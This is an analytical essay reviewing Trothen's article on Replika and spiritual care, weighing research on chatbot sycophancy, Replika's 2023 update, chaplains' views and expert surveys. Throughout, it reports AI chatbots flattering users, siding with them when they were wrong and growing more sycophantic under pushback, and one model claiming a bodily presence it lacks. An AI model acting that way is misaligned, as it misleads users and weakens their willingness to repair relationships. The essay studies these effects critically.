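Psychologists and computer scientists have since tested whether an affirming chatbot makes people less willing to repair a relationship. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 American adults to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what the user had done. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right (a 25% difference) and about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour (10%).

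The effects were larger in two experiments with written scenarios. The 1,605 participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. Compared with a disapproving reply, a sycophantic one lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 points in one experiment and 1.03 in the other. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. In the disapproving condition, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. As in the invented example, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

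Whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether people thought a human had written it, made no significant difference to how they judged themselves or to their willingness to make amends. A friend who always took their side would presumably do similar damage. These results therefore support Trothen's worry about affirmation more than any worry about machines as such. But chatbots may well affirm people more readily than friends do. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

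The experiments had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap between the groups could therefore be due to the sycophantic version making people less willing to apologise, the disapproving version making them more willing, or both.

Comparisons with a neutral chatbot are less alarming. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In the same team's three-week trial with 1,364 people, a sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. Blaming others is the main sign that someone needs reconciliation, so these results count against the strongest version of Trothen's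 prediction. An affirming chatbot may make people more sure of themselves without turning them further against others.

A sycophantic chatbot may also make people less inclined to talk to anyone else about a problem. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (a standardised difference, d, of 0.26), and expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). These effects of one conversation are small, but they matter because other people are the most likely source of a second point of view.

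Trothen thinks Replika can be a useful sounding board as long as users recognise its limits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that safeguard. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot less, but it did not reliably make them less convinced they were right or more willing to make amends. A banner is a weak way to teach people about a chatbot's limits, and advice from a chaplain might work better. But knowing that a chatbot flatters evidently isn't enough to cancel the effect of the flattery.

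These experiments recorded what ordinary adults thought and intended after discussing fairly everyday conflicts. None used Replika or measured a spiritual need. Probably few of the participants had the settled habit of blame that chaplains look for, and people who have it might react more strongly or hardly at all. Willingness to apologise is close to one outcome chaplains seek, but a person can apologise without forgiving anyone or feeling loved.

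### Chatbots that disagree or hear both sides

The disapproving chatbot in Cheng's experiments told the truth, if crudely, and was built on the same technology as the flattering one, so sycophancy isn't inevitable. Anthropic says that it trained a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on invented relationship problems, and that the model was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as the previous version. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from that training, because other things changed too. A chaplain has to repeat an unwelcome point when the person resists it, but in Anthropic's data Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. Users pushed back most often when the subject was a relationship.

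Companion chatbots have a commercial reason not to correct their users. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Replika once ranked its replies by users' up-votes, which was likely to favour flattery. Trothen's argument from Replika's purpose therefore remains strong for companion chatbots, though it does not apply to every chatbot.

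A chatbot can also help without confronting anyone. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people with a relationship problem either to talk to "Amanda", a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist, or to do a writing exercise. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and communication, and did about equally well on most of them. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either activity caused the improvement. It does suggest that a chatbot has no special advantage, since people in the writing group only described a disagreement and then looked at it as a neutral third party would. The researchers excluded anyone who reported violence or frequent emotional abuse, for whom advice to reconcile could be dangerous.

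Trothen's point about what Replika can't observe is harder to address with better training, but a chatbot can take input from more than one person. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes couples who used a chatbot together and often saw it as a neutral facilitator that could ease disagreements and bring their viewpoints together. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) reports a test of a system that prompted 18 couples to communicate better during conflicts by text. Empathetic prompts worked best. Both studies were small, and the participants were willing to work on their relationship together. Someone who blames their partner for everything may refuse to take part, and Replika is designed for one user at a time, which leaves the other person out.

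### Does Replika stay?

Trothen does see one way Replika might help with reconciliation. A caregiver has to stay with an angry person, and Replika can do so indefinitely. It may express hurt when a user rages at it, but it won't abandon them. Trothen suggests this could be a "stepping stone", because it shows users that not everyone leaves them when they lose control or blame someone unfairly.

The comparison with a caregiver is weaker than it looks, because Replika cannot choose whether to return to a user. When a chaplain comes back after a patient has shouted at her, the patient learns something because she could have stayed away. Replika's patient responses may also teach users that rage has no consequences, when they need to learn what it does to other people. Trothen cites no study of users who became calmer or more trusting after venting at Replika.

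Replika could also leave users by changing, as many found in February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how, on 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. An avatar that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old Replikas.

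De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the change, users wrote 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The researchers found no comparable rise in the share of negative posts in early 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so this change probably caused the reaction. But the posts came from people attached enough to Replika to write about it, so they show distress in that community but not how common it was among all Replika users. Software that classifies the mood of a post also can't diagnose grief or depression.

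Many users felt they had lost someone, even though the app and their accounts were still there. *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes one who compared it to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". De Freitas and colleagues call this "identity discontinuity", meaning that users no longer recognised the companion as the one they had known. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which concerns companion apps under new AI rules in China, cites research in which some users saw the loss of a companion as a departure and others as a death.

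These events do not contradict Trothen's narrow claim. Replika changed because of a regulator and a company, and there is no sign that it rejected anyone for being angry. But the events undermine the lesson Trothen hoped users would learn. An advertisement had said Replika would always be there, and then users met a sudden refusal with no explanation. That could easily confirm the mistrust of someone who expects others to let them down. A chaplain's visits end too, but the chaplain can tell the patient beforehand and say goodbye.

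An update in December 2020, before Trothen wrote, had already shown that Luka could disrupt users' relationships with their Replikas. According to Vidler and Middleweek, it wiped the history some users had built up, and forum members responded with grief. Replika could respond patiently to an angry user in 2022, but only as long as Luka left the software alone.

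## Supplement or replacement: the article's place in spiritual-care scholarship

Trothen's article, *Replika*, concludes that the chatbot may help people with some spiritual needs, but "only as a supplement", and only if they don't use it to replace human contact and spiritual expertise. Trothen warns that, at worst, it may amplify needs that are already unmet.

Trothen reaches this conclusion by comparing each need with what Replika provides. Its company and affirmation partly meet the need for self-worth and belonging, but do little to meet the need for a wise guide or for someone to hold the user to account. Someone who relies on Replika alone therefore goes without help that Trothen thinks has to come from people, and may end up more confused, more isolated or more certain of being blameless. Trothen recommends using Replika cautiously rather than avoiding it, and adds that its lack of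 wisdom may not matter much to users who want and expect only support.

The article's last warning is that people who humanise machines may end up "mechanizing ourselves". Trothen doesn't explain how this would happen. Perhaps people who get used to effortless company lose patience with ordinary company. This would fit the finding that users of a flattering chatbot expected friends to take more effort to understand them.

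Trothen concludes that Replika should supplement human relationships, "including relationships with wise spiritual leaders and caregivers". This is meant to protect both human contact and spiritual expertise, but people often have one without the other. A man with a devoted family may never have met a chaplain. If he talks to Replika about whether his life has amounted to anything, he isn't replacing a chaplain, but on a strict reading of Trothen's conclusion he still lacks a relationship he needs. Most of Replika's users are probably in his position. If so, the strict reading rules out most of the app's actual use, while a looser one, in which friends and family are enough, gives up much of the case for spiritual expertise.

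### People who have nobody to replace

Trothen's distinction between supplement and replacement fits even less well for people who have neither friends nor a chaplain, because they have no such support for Replika to add to or replace. Trothen does warn against relying on Replika alone, but mostly by pointing out that it is worse than "a trained professional". That is a good reason for people who have a chaplain to keep seeing them, but it doesn't help someone without one decide whether to download the app.

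For that person, the alternative to Replika might be praying, watching television or lying awake. Trothen comes close to this point twice, noting that some people get more affirmation from Replika than from other humans and that the value of human support depends on who provides it. But she then returns to the skilled caregiver as her standard.

Comparing a chatbot with no care at all would probably give different answers for different needs. A widow who has no visitors may have a slightly better evening with a chatbot and lose little by using it. A man who blames his sister for everything might do better alone than with a companion that takes his side. The comparison could therefore weaken Trothen's conclusion about belonging and strengthen it about reconciliation.

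There is little evidence either way. Neither of Trothen's two main studies of Replika users had a comparison group. The nearest thing to a test is Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which found no significant difference in loneliness between people who used Replika and people who played word games, but did not measure spiritual distress.

In 2024 the *Church Times*, a British Anglican newspaper, arranged a survey about AI in ministry. Among the first 1,772 people to respond, 20% would rather have AI ministry than none, and 19% would choose a good sermon by an AI over a bad one by a person. Trothen's article doesn't ask the first question, and the second reverses the article's usual comparison by pairing a good machine with a poor human. Both results suggest considerable resistance to AI ministry, which gives Trothen some support. However, people who answer a church newspaper's survey probably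 have a church to go to, so their answers can't show what would help someone who has no access to ministry.

In *What about spiritual needs?*, Simmerlein and Tretter (2024) argue that robots should only supplement human spiritual caregivers, and that a human caregiver should always be available. They are Protestant theologians who want health-care robots to offer prayer, meditation and spiritual conversation, which current models mostly do not. Under their guidelines, robots should offer this only to people who want it, cater for people of many traditions or none, and keep what users tell them confidential.

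This guideline turns Trothen's advice to users into a duty for institutions. A hospital can keep a chaplain on staff, but Luka can't supply Replika's users with friends. The guideline also depends on having enough chaplains, and a shortage of them is one of the most likely reasons for wanting a robot. Simmerlein and Tretter don't seem certain about it themselves. They say that robots should never replace human caregivers, but then list whether robots might complement, offer an alternative to or even replace human care among the questions still to be discussed.

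One of their examples, CARL, avoids the difficulty. It is a wheeled robot with a screen and two-way audio that lets people who are too ill or too far away to travel take part in a funeral. It adds to human contact because there is a person at each end. Trothen wondered whether Replika could connect its users to a wider community, and CARL is a clearer case of a machine that does.

### What chaplains and other experts think

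Trothen did not ask other practitioners for their views, but researchers did in two 2026 studies. For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They asked each chaplain to build four chatbots with an OpenAI tool for customising ChatGPT without programming: one for students in general and one for each of three fictional students. Maya had left the religion she grew up in, Leo was grieving for a close relative and falling behind in class, and Samira was devout and wanted regular support. The researchers interviewed the chaplains before and after they built the chatbots.

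A few of the chaplains were cautiously hopeful, but most focused on what the chatbots lacked. The researchers grouped their remarks under listening, connecting, carrying and wanting. The chaplains said they listen partly by staying silent, whereas a chatbot answers everything immediately. One noticed that if you tell it your mother has died, "you get 300 words back". They connect with students through facial expressions, tone of voice and the arrangement of the room. By carrying, they meant taking on some of a student's worry and being responsible for what they say in reply, in a kind of conversation one of them called "a meeting between two lives".

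The last theme, wanting, complicates Trothen's account. Trothen saw it as a benefit that Replika keeps asking about users who usually attend to everyone else. The chaplains disliked the chatbots' stream of questions, which felt to them like a demand for more information. One said that ChatGPT seems to want to be liked. Both reactions may be right, since a question can show interest or hurry someone who needs time. A chaplain in the room can see which is happening.

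On a standard questionnaire, these chaplains reported medium to high acceptance of generative AI. But they had only about five minutes for each chatbot, and none had built one before. Some of their complaints were about default settings, and a few lines of instruction would probably make the replies shorter, with fewer bullet points. The complaint about responsibility is harder to fix. No students tried the chatbots, so the study can't show whether the missing qualities would have mattered to them. Wester and colleagues note that their results contrast with other research in which people judged AI to be more compassionate than humans.

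One chaplain described something like the supplement Trothen proposes. Some of the young people who came for counselling had already been talking to Snapchat's AI, and it seemed to have helped in a way, but they still wanted to see a person. However, chaplains don't meet the students who talk to a chatbot and don't go on to seek counselling.

The second study was larger and covered AI of all kinds in professional spiritual care. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, published by Winiger, Smith and colleagues in July 2026, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the whole group answered, and can then revise their answers. The researchers invited 149 people, mainly chaplains, managers of chaplaincy departments, academics, and specialists in the ethics or theology of technology. Of these, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second. The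 results below are from the second round and exclude "do not know" answers.

| Statement | Panelists who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| AI can already assist with administrative and routine tasks | 77 of 81 (95.1%) |
| AI can already assist with direct patient engagement, such as conversation and words of comfort | 32 of 76 (42.1%) |
| AI will be able to assist with direct patient engagement in future | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
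| AI should be a support tool only, and a human should have final responsibility | 75 of 79 (94.9%) |
| AI may provide care independently if the task is simple or routine | 55 of 77 (71.4%) |
| Benefit to the patient is the test of good spiritual care, not whether the caregiver is human | 44 of 73 (60.3%) |

The fourth result is close to Trothen's conclusion, and the panel ranked loss of human connection as the greatest risk. The near-unanimity about administration suggests a supplement that Trothen did not consider. A program that writes a chaplain's reports could give the chaplain more time to talk to patients, without talking to them itself. The low figure for patient engagement also fits Trothen's doubts, though the question was about what AI can do, not what it should be allowed to do.

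The figure for independent care fits less easily. With 83 people on the panel, at least 47 must have agreed both that AI should only be a support tool and that it may sometimes provide care independently. They may have been thinking of an automatic message asking how a patient is, with a chaplain still responsible for it. On that view, people must be involved in care but not in every exchange. Trothen could accept this, since the article's only condition is that users also have human relationships. But the panel wasn't asked what counts as simple or routine, and a seemingly routine question about how someone slept can lead to a conversation about dying.

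The last result in the table reveals a tension in Trothen's thinking. Trothen defines spiritual enhancement by whether a technology helps people meet their needs, and most of the panel also judged by benefit. In the argument from otherness, however, Trothen values the encounter with another person for its own sake. The panel's answers show the same tension, since almost all members also agreed that human presence gives spiritual care a depth that AI cannot replicate.

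The panelists agreed more on limits than on the reasons for them. 86.8% said that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, but the panel did not reach consensus on whether such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate. Winiger and colleagues compare this to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This is encouraging for Trothen because it suggests that chaplains could adopt a supplement-only rule without accepting the theology behind part of the argument for it.

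The experts' agreement doesn't prove them right, however, and they had a professional interest in the answer. Nearly all of them worked in North America or Europe, most were chaplains or theologians, and three of the study's authors sat on the panel. No patients took part. The share who expected that AI might one day take over some tasks in spiritual care also rose from 54% in the first round to 80% in the second, after the panel had seen the group's answers and comments. The comments may have persuaded some members, while others may simply have moved towards the majority.

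### Whether better technology would change the answer

Trothen left room for AI to improve. Some scholars of religion and computing are more hopeful, and imagine an artificial spiritual companion that learns about one person over many years. It could guide that person through structured practices, such as the Ignatian examen, a daily prayer of review, or help them explore their doubts. In these scholars' view, the companion would still work alongside human advisers, so they disagree with Trothen mainly about how much a supplement could do.

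In *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor*, Wiseman (2024) argues that large language models are unsuited to spiritual companionship and that improving them won't change this. One reason is that companionship needs two beings with bodies, who can pray together, sit in silence and hold each other to account, whereas a language model only exchanges text. Wiseman also argues that these models generate the most predictable reply, so their advice is bound to be clichéd, and that they merely rephrase their earlier answers when a user asks for a deeper explanation. Wiseman describes Replika's slogan about an AI "who cares" as "a dangerous deception".

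The complaint about rephrasing matches Trothen's circular exchange with Replika, but it is no longer true of the best models. Predicting text doesn't limit a model to clichés, because the likelihood of a reply depends on everything the user has already said. The argument about bodies and accountability has held up better because it doesn't depend on how well a model writes. But Wiseman compares AI with what he calls a gold standard, a mature and prayerful friend who helps someone grow closer to God. Many human advisers wouldn't meet that standard either, so Trothen's comparison problem is more acute in Wiseman's argument. His argument is also mainly about Christian spiritual direction, whereas Trothen's is meant for people of any faith or none. He does allow that the right person might get some piecemeal benefit from generative AI, which again treats it as a supplement.

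In November 2026, Warmenhoven, Aartsen and Notermans, of the spiritual care department at Maastricht University Medical Centre, replied to the Delphi study in *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care* (2026). They point out that people already take existential questions to chatbots, before chaplains have decided what AI is for. This is a practical difficulty for any supplement-only rule, including Trothen's, because a hospital can decide how its staff use AI but not whom or what patients talk to on their own.

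They also describe a small test from December 2025. Two of them gave four models (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5) a situation chaplains often meet, in which someone sitting with their dying father doesn't know what to do or how to be. Asked in Dutch to act as spiritual care providers, the models did fairly well at giving information, reassuring the person and treating their feelings as normal. In Grok 4's reply, such a moment is "like a storm in which everything familiar seems to shake", an apt comparison that also lends some support to Wiseman's point about cliché. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply included the sentence "I move a little closer and take my time before I reply". A chaplain might do that, but Claude can't move closer, and its reply imitates the bodily presence that Wiseman says it lacks.

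Warmenhoven and colleagues say that the models treat existential questions as problems to solve, lack the skill to bring the right text to the right person at the right moment, and have no experience of mortality to share. A single scenario is weak evidence for the first two limitations, especially as the commentary mentions no human chaplain's reply for comparison. The third doesn't depend on the test, and better writing by the models wouldn't remove it, though it may not matter to the person at the bedside. The commentary also cites a 2025 article by the theologian Ron Cole-Turner, whose earlier work on spiritual enhancement Trothen drew on. The article reports that participants who shared parts of their spiritual lives with a chatbot experienced it as a guide and companion. That is more than the "modest" help Trothen expected, but their experience doesn't show that the chatbot guided them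 well.

Warmenhoven and colleagues end their commentary by asking whether someone could have what the philosopher Martin Buber called an I-Thou relationship with an AI, and they leave the question open. In an I-Thou relationship each is fully present to the other, while in an I-It relationship a person treats the other as an object. Buber thought that people could have an I-Thou relationship with an animal or even a tree, because it depends on how they choose to relate.

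If a tree can be a Thou, a chatbot's lack of human experience isn't enough to disqualify it, since a tree doesn't know that it will die either. But a tree has a life of its own and doesn't grow to suit whoever is looking at it. A companion chatbot that adapts to its user may be a worse candidate for that reason, which connects Buber's question to Trothen's worry about otherness. Even if a chatbot could be a Thou, that would not overturn Trothen's conclusion, because a person can have a profound encounter with a tree without the tree being able to do a chaplain's job.

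### Who cites the article

Trothen hoped the article would start a conversation about the spiritual effects of companion chatbots. The next article in the same special issue, Loewen-Colón and Mosurinjohn's *Fabulation, Machine Agents, and Spiritually Authorizing Encounters*, also addressed the subject. More scholarship has followed, and much of it takes a position close to Trothen's. But Simmerlein and Tretter, Wester and colleagues, Winiger and colleagues, and Warmenhoven and colleagues do not include Trothen's article in their reference lists, so there is no sign that it led them to that position.

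Their agreement counts for less because most of these writers are theologians, chaplains or researchers who asked chaplains for their views, and they could be expected to value human presence. They also draw on some of the same sources. Wester and colleagues cite the interviews with Replika users by Skjuve's team, which were one of Trothen's two main sources on what the app does for people.
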